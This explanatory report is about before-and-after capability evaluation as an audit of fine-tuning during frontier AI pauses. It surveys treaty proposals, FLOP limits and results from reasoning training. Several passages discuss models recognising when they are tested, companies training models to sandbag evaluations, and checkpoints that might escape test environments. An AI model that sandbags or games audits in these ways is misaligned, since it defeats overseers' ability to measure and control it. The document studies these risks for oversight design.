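# Before-and-After Capability Evaluation as an Audit of Permitted Fine-Tuning Runs

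## What the audit checks and where it has been proposed

A frontier pause is a commitment or rule to stop training that would push AI capability beyond the best existing models. Companies build these models in stages. In pretraining, the long and expensive stage, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents. This training adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that store what it learns. Fine-tuning is any further training of a trained model. The model can learn by imitating good answers or by reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and the training procedure reinforces whatever led to success. Many developers call this later work post-training.

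Pauses mostly apply to pretraining and the largest reinforcement-learning runs. Smaller fine-tuning runs usually continue, and they can also make a model more capable, sometimes considerably. A developer could therefore comply fully with a pause and still have a stronger model at the end of it. Before-and-after evaluation is a proposed check on this.

The check compares a model with its own earlier self. Developers save checkpoints as they train, which are copies of the weights at one moment. The checkpoint from which a fine-tuning run starts is the parent model, and the model that comes out of the run is the tuned model. An evaluator puts both through the same capability evaluation, a set of scored tasks that shows what a model can do: find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software, say, or carry out a small machine-learning research project. The capability gain is the difference:

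gain = score of the tuned model − score of the parent model

The run passes if the model improves by no more than an agreed margin on each frontier capability, meaning each ability the pause is intended to keep from advancing.

A tuned model must stay within the margin on every test, because an average can hide a large gain on one of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a parent model solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks and 20 of 100 research tasks, and that the margin is five points on each. A tuned model that solves 43 and 18 passes, but one that solves 38 and 31 fails because its research score rose by eleven points. It would have passed under a rule based on the average, which rose by only 4.5 points.

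### Why a pause leaves some fine-tuning open

A company that sells access to a model has to keep updating it. Users find ways around its safeguards, the software it connects to changes, or a hospital wants a version that can handle its own records. Any of these can require a fine-tuning run. Safety fixes often involve training too. The alignment work OpenAI described in the summer of 2026 included better reward models (the systems that score a model's attempts during reinforcement learning) and training to make models more honest about their own actions and limits.

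The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains a draft treaty by the institute, a Berkeley research organisation that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Even this strict treaty would let people keep using models that existed before it took effect and fine-tune them up to a fixed amount of computation. The draft also leaves room for exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

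The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation from August 2026, describes a temporary pause in which companies must spend all of their computing power on serving outside customers. This would rule out fine-tuning, leaving nothing to audit. But it would also stop safety training, and the project regards this version as a stopgap. If safety work is allowed again, someone must decide what counts as safety work. The project expects a regulator to find that very hard, because the company knows more than the regulator and because most research is probably a mixture of safety and capability.

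Two companies slowed down in 2026 but continued smaller work. For two weeks in August, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and the company had early evidence that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in OpenAI's safety framework. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI then kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it ran "smaller-scale training and evaluations" to study the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards. That purpose is plausible, but "smaller-scale" describes only the size of the runs, not their effect on the model's abilities.

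Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) adds, from the notes to the same essay, that smaller-scale internal research continued and would make up for part of the lost time. Neither company had adopted a frontier pause in the full sense. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, and argues for slowing down.

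Outsiders could verify very little of this. A commenter named Archimedes, writing under StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one generation of models and would spend those weeks and computing power on post-training them, as it would have anyway. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day the run begins. It does acknowledge that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in its stock-market prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, had made the general complaint in September, when he told Fortune (2026) that the field needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions to slow down.

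A before-and-after test would resolve only some of these doubts. It could show whether the fine-tuning that filled the gap had made the existing models stronger, which is essentially what Archimedes asked, but it could not confirm when Anthropic meant to start pretraining.

### The audit in order

The audit has five steps.

1. Declare. Before training starts, the developer registers the run: which checkpoint is the parent, what data and method the run will use, how much computation it will take, and what it is for. Developer and evaluator settle the tests and the margin now, while neither knows the result.
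2. Measure. The evaluator tests the parent model. This includes elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do by means of prompts, tools, extra computation or training. A half-hearted attempt here makes the later gain look larger than it is.
3. Train. The developer carries out the run as declared, saves checkpoints on the way, and enters them in a lineage record, a log of which model each checkpoint came from and with what data and computation.
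4. Measure again. The evaluator tests the tuned model on the same tasks, with the same effort and in the same harness (the software around a model in a test, which supplies its tools and memory and limits its time and retries).
5. Decide. If every gain lies within the margin, the developer may use the tuned model. If one does not, the tuned model stays locked away and work returns to the parent. A result too close to call means more testing.

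The audit's main advantage over rules that classify research as safety or capability is that its result does not depend on the developer's intent. A run described as a safety fix fails if it raises the hacking score by eleven points, and a purely commercial run passes if frontier capabilities stay the same. The declared purpose still helps evaluators decide where to look. If a run on medical records improves a model's programming, they should ask why, even when the improvement is within the margin.

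The audit can compare the fine-tuned model with its parent or with the pause-date model, a copy kept unchanged since the pause began. The first comparison isolates the effect of a single run, while the second captures all changes since the pause began, including small gains that each passed the audit individually.

### Computation limits in the draft treaty

Three published proposals come close to this audit, and the differences between them and a test of every run are instructive. The most detailed is the draft treaty. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, envisage a coalition under American and Chinese leadership that limits the scale of training and bans research that leads towards superintelligence. The unit for scale is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single arithmetic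 step; the total over a run measures how much computation went into it. The limits are these:

| Computation in the run | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² FLOP and the applicable ceiling | Declaration, approval in advance, monitoring; the governing body can pause the run |
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |

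The Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimates that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model not far from the frontier of its day, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. It estimates that a 10²⁴ FLOP run costs about a million dollars, and calculates that one would take 730 days on sixteen H100 processors, Nvidia's standard data-centre chip of a few years ago. The same sixteen chips would reach the post-training ceiling in 73 days and the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP in a little over a week. A small group with modest hardware could therefore do fine-tuning that stays below the monitoring threshold, and under the draft it would not need anyone's approval.

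The declared band has much in common with steps one and three of the audit, but there the governing body examines the inputs to the run. It checks the amount of computation, and the institute expects it to whitelist training methods, allowing algorithms that existed before the agreement and treating newer ones as violations. These limits do not cap what the resulting model can do. A company could fine-tune one of today's strongest models with 9 × 10²² FLOP and familiar methods, and obtain a model more capable than any that existed when the treaty took effect.

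Among the limitations of computation thresholds, the institute lists uncertainty over how computation in post-training affects performance, which researchers understand less well than the effect of computation in pretraining. Thresholds are therefore least informative for the kind of training that the treaty leaves open. This is less of a problem for the drafters because they mainly want to ensure that nobody trains a superintelligence. They recommend staying below today's frontier as a precaution, since nobody knows how far above it the danger begins, and can tolerate a modest gain from fine-tuning. Someone who wants capability to stop rising altogether, for example because of job losses, can't accept that gain and has a far greater need to measure capability directly.

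### Unexplained gains and adjustable limits

In June 2026, Aaron Scher, the first author of the draft treaty, came closer to a capability test in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). The paper lists 28 ways of checking that nobody is doing forbidden AI research, from whistleblower rewards to sting operations. One is to have third parties evaluate AI models for unexplained capability gains. The treaty constrains computation and research so that capability will stop improving. If it improves anyway, computation or research must still be advancing, and inspectors have reason to investigate. Scher considers this most useful where inspectors can see little of the development work itself, for instance because governments lack the will to demand more access.

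Scher heavily qualifies the proposal. Inspectors need access to the model, so the method cannot be used on an entirely secret project. Researchers also have no sound basis for predicting a model's abilities from the inputs to its development, and they lack evaluation techniques that work reliably on models that increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Scher concludes that measured performance "cannot provide definitive evidence" and can only indicate a need for further investigation. The entry comes eleventh in its group of twelve mechanisms, which the paper orders by an informal judgement of priority.

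Some of this applies less strongly to the before-and-after audit. To call a gain "unexplained", an inspector needs to predict how capable the model should be given its inputs, and nobody can do that well. The audit measures the parent model instead, so it doesn't require a forecast of the tuned model's score from data and computation. Test-aware models are still as much of a problem, and arguably a bigger one, because a fixed pass rule gives the developer a known target and a reason to want a low second score. After a bad result, Scher would open an investigation into the organisation, whereas the audit withholds one model.

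Another entry in the same catalogue describes something closer to a test of every run, but with a different measure. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit programming text to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below some threshold on tests of AI research ability. The aim is to stop anyone from building AI systems that could automate forbidden research. This rule caps the final score and involves no measurement beforehand. Scher also warns that establishing an upper limit on what an AI system can do is not currently feasible. Measuring the difference between two scores is less demanding than finding a true maximum, but it has the same problem whenever the evaluation draws out one model's abilities more fully than the other's.

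The AI Futures Project's second option uses capability measurements to adjust rules on how companies spend their computing power. A company must spend at least a set share on serving outside customers (70% in the example) and at least another share on safety research whose code and results it publishes (25%). The government measures frontier capability and raises these minimums if progress is too fast. For the measurement, the project suggests a single figure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, plus some private tests to make it harder for companies to game. Auditors would see evaluations of internal models as well as released ones.

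This would regulate a company's models as a whole. No individual run would pass or fail, and a fine-tuning run that added a dangerous skill would register only if it moved the index. The invented example above shows the risk, since a gain of eleven points in one area shrank to 4.5 in the average. The AI Futures Project does consider giving more weight to risky abilities, such as automating AI research, which would help. It also foresees that companies may train their models to underperform on purpose, known as sandbagging. It thinks auditors could probably catch them by fine-tuning the models on research tasks and by having automated auditors search the company's research for signs of such training. Companies would have the same incentive to sandbag under any audit with a pass rule.

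Later in the autumn, the companies proposed ceilings. According to UA.News, Amodei wants American law to require a risk assessment before each new training run and testing by government or licensed auditors. The law would also ban training or deploying models above certain capability levels without adequate safeguards, with an agency setting the levels. He also wants evaluators to have employee-like access inside the companies. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed limits that all developers would promise not to cross until they can monitor AI behaviour better. According to do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, Pachocki did not name a first limit or a date.

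Pachocki's limits would rest partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports that log-perplexity fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 for an OpenAI model that began to resolve open mathematical problems, and that the company expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.7. Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026) objects that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word, which lowers their perplexity per piece and makes it misleading to compare the two companies. This objection mostly doesn't apply to a before-and-after comparison, because the parent and tuned models normally split text the same way.

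A different weakness makes perplexity unsuitable for auditing fine-tuning. As OpenAI's own post says, step-by-step reasoning raises a model's abilities without lowering its perplexity. Reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason better could therefore greatly improve its performance on real tasks without changing its perplexity score, and an evaluator who used perplexity alone would pass the run.

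### Cost and practical experience

The audit covers declared runs, and money spent on it can't be spent looking for hidden ones. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two rival powers and finds that voluntary cooperation lasts only as long as both sides gain more from the pause than they must pay for enough monitoring to discourage cheating. In the worked example, the agreement holds through month 18.9. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The inputs are assumptions, so the exact months matter little, but the sensitivity to cost is a reason to ask early which runs need a full test. Gan bases the pause on the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", which relies on declared computing power, chip counts, open research and a rule that all training takes place in audited data centres.

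These proposals give an auditor little practical experience to draw on. Scher cites a precedent for most of the 28 mechanisms, such as the resident inspectors whom the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, but none for capability evaluation. The AI Futures Project calls its ideas tentative and recommends that government and companies pilot them, along with the means of verifying them.

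### The objection that testing comes too late

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute would in principle prefer to limit capability rather than computation. It rejects capability limits because developers learn what a model can do only after they have trained it, "and by then it might be too late", since a sufficiently dangerous model may be impossible to contain. This objection bears directly on the audit. A developer can estimate computation before the run begins, so an authority can refuse permission in advance. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that assessments of existential risk must be forward-looking, because checking afterwards is no help when a single failure is irreversible.

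The objection is strong for a new and much larger pretrained model, but weaker for a fine-tuning run, which starts from a model whose abilities the evaluator has just measured and changes it gradually. The evaluator can test some checkpoints during the run, stop it if a score approaches the margin, and keep every new checkpoint locked until it has passed. The draft treaty already provides the power to stop runs above 10²² FLOP. Testing during the run limits any surprise to what can change between two tests, so the spacing of the tests matters for safety. An evaluator should test more often during reinforcement learning on hacking or AI research than during a run that changes the tone of a customer-service assistant.

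A locked-up checkpoint can still do harm, because the evaluator has to run it to test it, and a serious test of hacking ability gives the model tools and something to attack. OpenAI took this risk seriously in August, when, according to Help Net Security, it tightened security in the environments where it trains and evaluates frontier models and suspended research-cluster work in which models could execute code or use tools with internet access. Continuous monitoring is also possible, though OpenAI estimates that its own adds 20% to the inference computation it covers. That system is designed to detect break-ins, data theft and destructive behaviour rather than measure growth in ability.

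The reply works only up to a certain level of danger. If a few days of fine-tuning could turn a manageable model into one that escapes its test environment, no schedule of tests would be safe, and the only protection would be to refuse the run. So a limit on computation, or on the kind of training, has to come before the audit. The developer's declaration should also state in advance, if the run fails, who will hold the weights, whether anyone may continue training from them, and when the developer must delete them.

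## How much capability a fine-tuning run can add

The audit is useful only if it can detect gains of the size that fine-tuning produces. Published before-and-after results range from a drop in test score to a fivefold rise, and the cost of a run does not reliably predict where in that range its result will fall.

### Compute-equivalent gain

Scores on different tests are hard to compare. Ten points on a mathematics exam may reflect more progress than ten points on a general-knowledge quiz, or less. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit. They reviewed techniques for improving a model after its initial training and asked how much extra training computation would have bought the same improvement. They call the answer the compute-equivalent gain, and calculate it in four steps:

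1. Take a model trained with computation C and record its score, p.
2. Apply the technique and record the new score, p*.
3. Estimate C′, the training computation that a model without the technique would need to reach p*.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Toolformer, for example, is a model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights) that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. Its pretraining took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP and the fine-tuning about 10¹⁹, or roughly 0.1% as much. On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. C′ for those tests must therefore be above 3.1 × 10²³, and the gain is more than 3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²², or about 20. On translation, Toolformer showed no significant improvement even though one of its tools was a translator,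 so the gain there is 1.

Most of the techniques in the review had a gain above 5, while the fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Gains can be uneven across tasks. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that learned from human demonstrations and ratings, gained more than 3,900 on following instructions, more than 130 on some other language tests, and nothing on many others. The gain on following instructions is probably so large because a raw pretrained model follows them badly.

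These numbers are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, and they don't have high confidence in any single estimate. Toolformer and GPT-3 also come from different model families, which differ in more than computation. Several of the techniques, such as prompting a model to reason step by step, involve no training, so auditors should treat them as elicitation and apply them to the model both before and after fine-tuning.

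The unit helps an auditor connect a test score with the purpose of a pause. If the pause forbids pretraining a model with ten times the computation, and a fine-tuning run has a compute-equivalent gain of 20 on hacking tasks, then the run has improved performance on those tasks more than the forbidden pretraining would have. But estimating C′ requires larger models for comparison, and at the frontier there aren't any, so the auditor would have to extrapolate. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge that the unit also fails for tasks the parent model cannot do at all.

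### Two reasoning runs from 2025

The best-known before-and-after results come from efforts to build reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before they answer. In *s1*, one of the cheapest experiments, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model with 32 billion parameters, to imitate 1,000 worked solutions. The training took 26 minutes on sixteen H100 processors. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) puts the cost at a few tens of dollars. Based on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate of what sixteen H100s can do, the run used about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 1/400 of the amount at which monitoring begins under the draft treaty.

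| Test | Before | After | After, with budget forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30 competition mathematics problems) | 26.7% | 50.0% | 56.7% |
| MATH500 (500 competition mathematics problems) | 84.0% | 92.6% | 93.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (198 PhD-level science questions) | 49.0% | 56.6% | 59.6% |

In budget forcing, the harness inserts the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop reasoning, which makes it continue. An audit should apply this to both models or to neither, so the fair comparison is between the first two columns of scores. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that accuracy rises with permitted thinking time whether or not a model has had this kind of training, mainly because a tight length limit lowers the score. This finding weakens the s1 team's claim about thinking time but doesn't affect the before-and-after gain. On AIME, that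 gain is only seven problems, from eight to fifteen.

The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Muennighoff and colleagues began with 59,000 questions, discarded those that the parent or a smaller model could already answer, and picked a varied set of 1,000 from the rest. Choosing 1,000 at random or taking the longest solutions made the AIME result around 30% worse on average, while training on all 59,000 brought no substantial improvement. According to *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025), the benefit of such training also varies widely between base models, and those with three billion parameters or fewer don't consistently benefit. An auditor can therefore infer almost nothing about the likely gain from a declaration of "1,000 examples, half an hour".

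The solutions in s1's training examples came from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, a stronger model than Qwen. Training on a stronger model's output is known as distillation. During a pause, a frontier model has no stronger model to distill from unless its developer holds an unreleased one or a competitor is ahead. Runs like s1 therefore mostly help other models catch up with the frontier, which can still matter if the pause covers every model near it.

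DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used reinforcement learning instead and needed no teacher. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company made DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and logic problems whose answers a program could check. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions, with 16 attempts at each. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to 86.7%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put the reinforcement learning at 100,000 processor-hours, or 3.75% of the pretraining computation.

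The 62-point gain is larger than what an auditor would see at the frontier. The parent was a raw pretrained model with no training in answering questions, whereas a frontier developer would normally start a permitted run from a finished product. At step 8,200, DeepSeek also doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The score jumped at that point, so part of the gain came with more room for the model to reason.

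The company's main model, DeepSeek-R1, gives a more realistic picture because it went through several stages of fine-tuning. In two of them, reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned to answer questions:

| Test | First reinforcement-learning stage | Final reinforcement-learning stage |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 59.0 → 74.0 | 78.1 → 79.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 66.1 → 70.7 | 71.2 → 71.5 |
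| LiveCodeBench (programming problems) | 57.5 → 63.5 | 64.6 → 65.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 39.6 → 44.6 | 45.6 → 49.2 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 6.7 → 25.6 | 44.8 → 53.3 |
| ArenaHard (quality of answers to user requests) | 77.0 → 73.2 | 75.6 → 92.3 |

Part of the first stage's gain was a recovery of lost performance. Before that stage, DeepSeek had trained the model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, and the company thinks this small dataset hurt its performance. R1-Zero, which started from the same pretrained model but skipped that step, scored 77.9 on AIME. Comparing the first stage's result with its parent model would show a gain of fifteen points, although the result was still below R1-Zero's score.

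The final stage is the kind of run a developer might propose during a pause. Its main purpose was to make the model more helpful and harmless, though it also included further reasoning problems. If the audit allowed gains of up to five points, the run would pass on AIME, GPQA, LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench but fail on Aider-Polyglot, where the model gained 8.5 points. DeepSeek calls the stage's improvements in code and mathematics marginal, and explains that most of the reasoning training took place in earlier stages.

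### How gains grow with computation

If the first round of reasoning training brings the biggest improvement, later rounds should bring less. Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta or American universities, tested this over more than 400,000 processor-hours of reinforcement learning. They found that the score on held-out problems follows an S-shaped curve:

score after training − starting score = (A − starting score) × 1 / (1 + (M / C)ᴮ)

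Here C is the computation spent so far, A is the ceiling that the score approaches, M is the computation at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the steepness of the curve. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model starts at 30%, the ceiling is 60%, M is 5,000 processor-hours and B is 1. The score reaches 45% after 5,000 hours and 54% after 20,000. Another 20,000 hours add less than three points.

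In their largest test, Khatri and colleagues trained a model with eight billion parameters for 100,000 processor-hours. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours closely predicted the results for the rest. An evaluator who tests checkpoints during a permitted run could use such a curve to forecast whether the run will exceed the margin. But Khatri and colleagues' forecast was for problems from the same mathematics collection as the training data. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested similar curves in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* and found that their reliability varied with the mix of training data and the subject of the test, so a method that forecasts mathematics well may forecast hacking poorly.

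The ceiling can also move. When Khatri and colleagues calculated the model's final layer with higher numerical precision, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. A developer whose runs have levelled off could therefore start improving again after a change that looks trivial in a declaration. Developers are also learning to make better use of a given amount of training computation. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that the best model size, batch size and learning rate can be predicted from that amount. Such improvements raise the gain available from a run of fixed size, so an auditor should treat figures from 2025 as out of date.

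A parent model's test score is an unreliable guide to the score it can reach through reinforcement learning. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared scores after reinforcement learning with pretraining loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, and found a correlation between −0.93 and −0.99. Models that had learned to predict text better also reasoned better after reinforcement learning. Scores just before reinforcement learning followed the loss less closely, so two parents with similar scores could end up with very different ones. Perplexity is unsuitable as the pass test, but it could help an auditor decide which parent models to watch most closely.

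### Created or surfaced ability

Researchers disagree about where these gains come from. Training might create an ability, or it might bring to the surface something the parent model could already do occasionally. To separate the two, they give each model many attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over all the problems in a test. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each independent attempt, then

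pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@100 is closer to the share of problems that the model can solve at all. Here is an invented test of ten problems, with one parent and three possible outcomes of training:

| Model | Chance of success per attempt | Pass@1 | Pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10% on eight problems, zero on two | 8% | 80% |
| Tuned, ability surfaced | 60% on the same eight, zero on two | 48% | 80% |
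| Tuned, range narrowed | 80% on six, zero on four | 48% | 60% |
| Tuned, ability created | 60% on eight, 5% on one, zero on one | 48.5% | 90% |

Someone who gave each model a single attempt would see a gain of about 40 points in all three cases and could not tell them apart.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, mostly found that reinforcement learning narrowed the range of problems a model could solve. They compared Qwen2.5 models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, Llama-3.1-8B and several others with versions of the same models after reinforcement learning. The tuned models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models solved more when given tens or hundreds. With 128 attempts per problem on Minerva, a mathematics test, a 32-billion-parameter original model solved about 9% more of the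 problems than its tuned version. In one of the team's own runs, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

A parent model given hundreds of attempts may get some answers right by luck. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the parent's correct answers to the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. For 24 of the 25 problems it solved, at least one chain of reasoning was sound. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing almost never produces code that passes every test. On AIME 2024, the parent could also solve nearly all the problems that the tuned model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that this training makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already has.

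By contrast, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions did better than the original model at every number of attempts. By this standard, training a model to imitate a stronger one can create new ability.

Reinforcement learning might plausibly not add capability, because a problem the model never solves offers no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out this obstacle and argues that a suitable sequence of problems can get past it. ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu and colleagues, trained for longer instead and reported that prolonged reinforcement learning widened the range of problems a model could solve.

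Cheng and colleagues (2026) partly reconcile these results. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT, open models from Alibaba and Google, for 200 steps on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result was that pass@1 rose and pass@1024 fell, which agrees with Yue and colleagues. But on a task called BoxNet, which the parent rarely solved, Qwen's pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9% and its pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. ProRL's large gains also appeared mostly where the parent had started low.

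Cheng and colleagues then sampled sixteen answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, before and after training, and compared the methods used. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the tuned model's answers used a method that appeared in none of the parent's sixteen answers to the same question. On one programming question, the parent compared every pair of positions in all sixteen answers, while the tuned model used a faster binary search in eleven of its sixteen. Sixteen answers are too few to establish that the parent would never have used binary search, so this may not be a new ability.

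More attempts don't fully settle whether training created an ability, either. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 100,000 attempts. Its pass@1024 is about 1%. If training raises the success rate to one in 100, pass@1024 rises to almost 100%, and the ability seems new. Cheng and colleagues prove, in a simplified mathematical model, that training can widen or narrow the range of problems a model can solve in a given number of attempts without adding any new strategies. Calling an ability "created" therefore partly means that it was too rare to find before training.

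Present evidence suggests that short reinforcement-learning runs on mathematics mostly bring out abilities the parent model already had, and widen the range of problems it can solve mainly where the parent seldom succeeded. Much less is known about the runs that would worry an auditor most. The experiments behind this evidence used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and none trained a frontier model to act over many steps, as hacking requires. Yue and colleagues suggest that the lack of such multi-step interaction may explain why they found no new abilities.

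### What surfaced ability means for the audit

Surfaced ability can matter a great deal to the people who use a model. In the invented example, the parent needs many attempts where the tuned model usually needs one or two, and someone has to pick out the attempt that worked. This is easy for some tasks. An attacker with a copy of the target software can run a hundred attempted exploits and see which one succeeds, so the parent already poses much of the danger, though it takes more attempts. On a live network, however, a failed attempt may set off an alarm, and in research there is often no quick way to recognise the one good plan among a hundred. In those cases, raising the success rate from 8% to 48% gives users something they did not have.

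But the parent model would already have shown some of this ability if it had been well elicited. If the evaluator gives both models a hundred attempts and a program that checks the answers, the gain in the "surfaced" row is zero instead of 40 points. The auditor should record both figures, because the 40-point gain describes how much more reliable the model has become, and the zero describes how far its range has grown.

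Without a checker, extra attempts don't always raise the original model to the fine-tuned model's score. Muennighoff and colleagues let the original Qwen model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but it still scored below s1. Majority voting discards a correct answer that appears only a few times, whereas pass@64 would count the problem as solved.

If training does create an ability, repeated sampling from the parent won't reveal it in advance, so an auditor can first detect it by testing the tuned model. That test also needs many attempts per problem. On BoxNet, Gemma's pass@1 fell after training while its pass@1024 rose. An auditor who allowed one attempt per problem would have recorded a loss and approved a model that could solve more problems than its parent.

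### Gains and losses outside the trained domain

BoxNet also illustrates spillover, since Cheng and colleagues had trained both models only on mathematics. Such effects are hard to predict. After training on identical data, Qwen and Gemma moved in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved Qwen's programming but did not help everywhere. On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the addition reversed whether training raised or lowered Qwen's pass@k at large k. An auditor therefore can't infer a run's side effects from its subject, or from what the same data did to another company's model. The tests have to cover every frontier capability, including those the declaration doesn't mention.

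DeepSeek-R1's first reinforcement-learning stage concentrated on reasoning, yet the model's score on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 17.8% to 28.2%. This was probably also a recovery, because R1-Zero had scored 30.3%.

Losses are common too, especially after imitation training. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma on 40,000 solutions written by a larger Qwen model. Gemma got worse on every test outside mathematics. Qwen got worse on many of them but improved on some tests of knowledge and planning, and it beat the versions trained by reinforcement learning on GPQA Diamond. The solutions probably suited Qwen better than Gemma because a Qwen model wrote them. Cheng and colleagues argue that imitation reinforces only the methods in the examples, while reinforcement learning rewards any method that gets the right answer and so preserves more of the parent model's behaviour.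 Reinforcement learning can still worsen performance on another task if it suppresses a method that task needs.

R1-Zero often mixed Chinese and English in its reasoning, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for keeping to one language, even though its experiments showed that this slightly lowered performance. A developer could reasonably make the same trade-off during a pause. The auditor should not treat the loss as permanent, because R1's recovery on AIME shows that a later run can restore performance that an earlier one reduced.

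## Setting the pass rule before the run

Once the evaluator has seen the tuned model's scores, any gap in the pass rule becomes an argument about that particular model. The developer has paid for the run and wants to use the result, so it will favour whichever test, comparison or margin lets the model through. Both sides therefore need to fix five things in writing before training starts. For an imaginary run, the agreement might look like this:

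| What to fix | Example |
|---|---|
| Capabilities covered | Hacking, AI research, knowledge useful for biological weapons, and general ability |
| Model compared against | The parent, as entered in the lineage record, and the best model of the day the pause began |
| Unit | Percentage of tasks solved, on a named version of each test; index points for general ability |
| Margin | Three percentage points in each domain, two index points overall |
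| Consequences | Pass: the developer may use the model. Fail: it returns to the parent. Undecided: one more round of tests, during which the model stays locked away |

### Two readings of "no frontier gain"

A rule against frontier gains can mean that a tuned model may not exceed its own parent, or that it may not exceed the best model that existed when the pause began. The two rules are equivalent if the parent is that best model, but a model tuned from a weaker parent can fail the first and pass the second.

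DeepSeek's models show how. Suppose a pause had begun on 1 January 2025, with a margin of two points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the figures that Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the index, used in September 2026, the strongest model on that date was OpenAI's o1:

| Model | Released | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | 128.6 to 135.6 |
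| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | 137.3 to 140.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |

R1 scored 6.6 points more than V3, so it fails under the parent reading. It was still three points below o1, so it passes under the frontier reading. (V3 stands in for the parent here. R1 actually started from V3-Base, from which DeepSeek had also tuned V3.)

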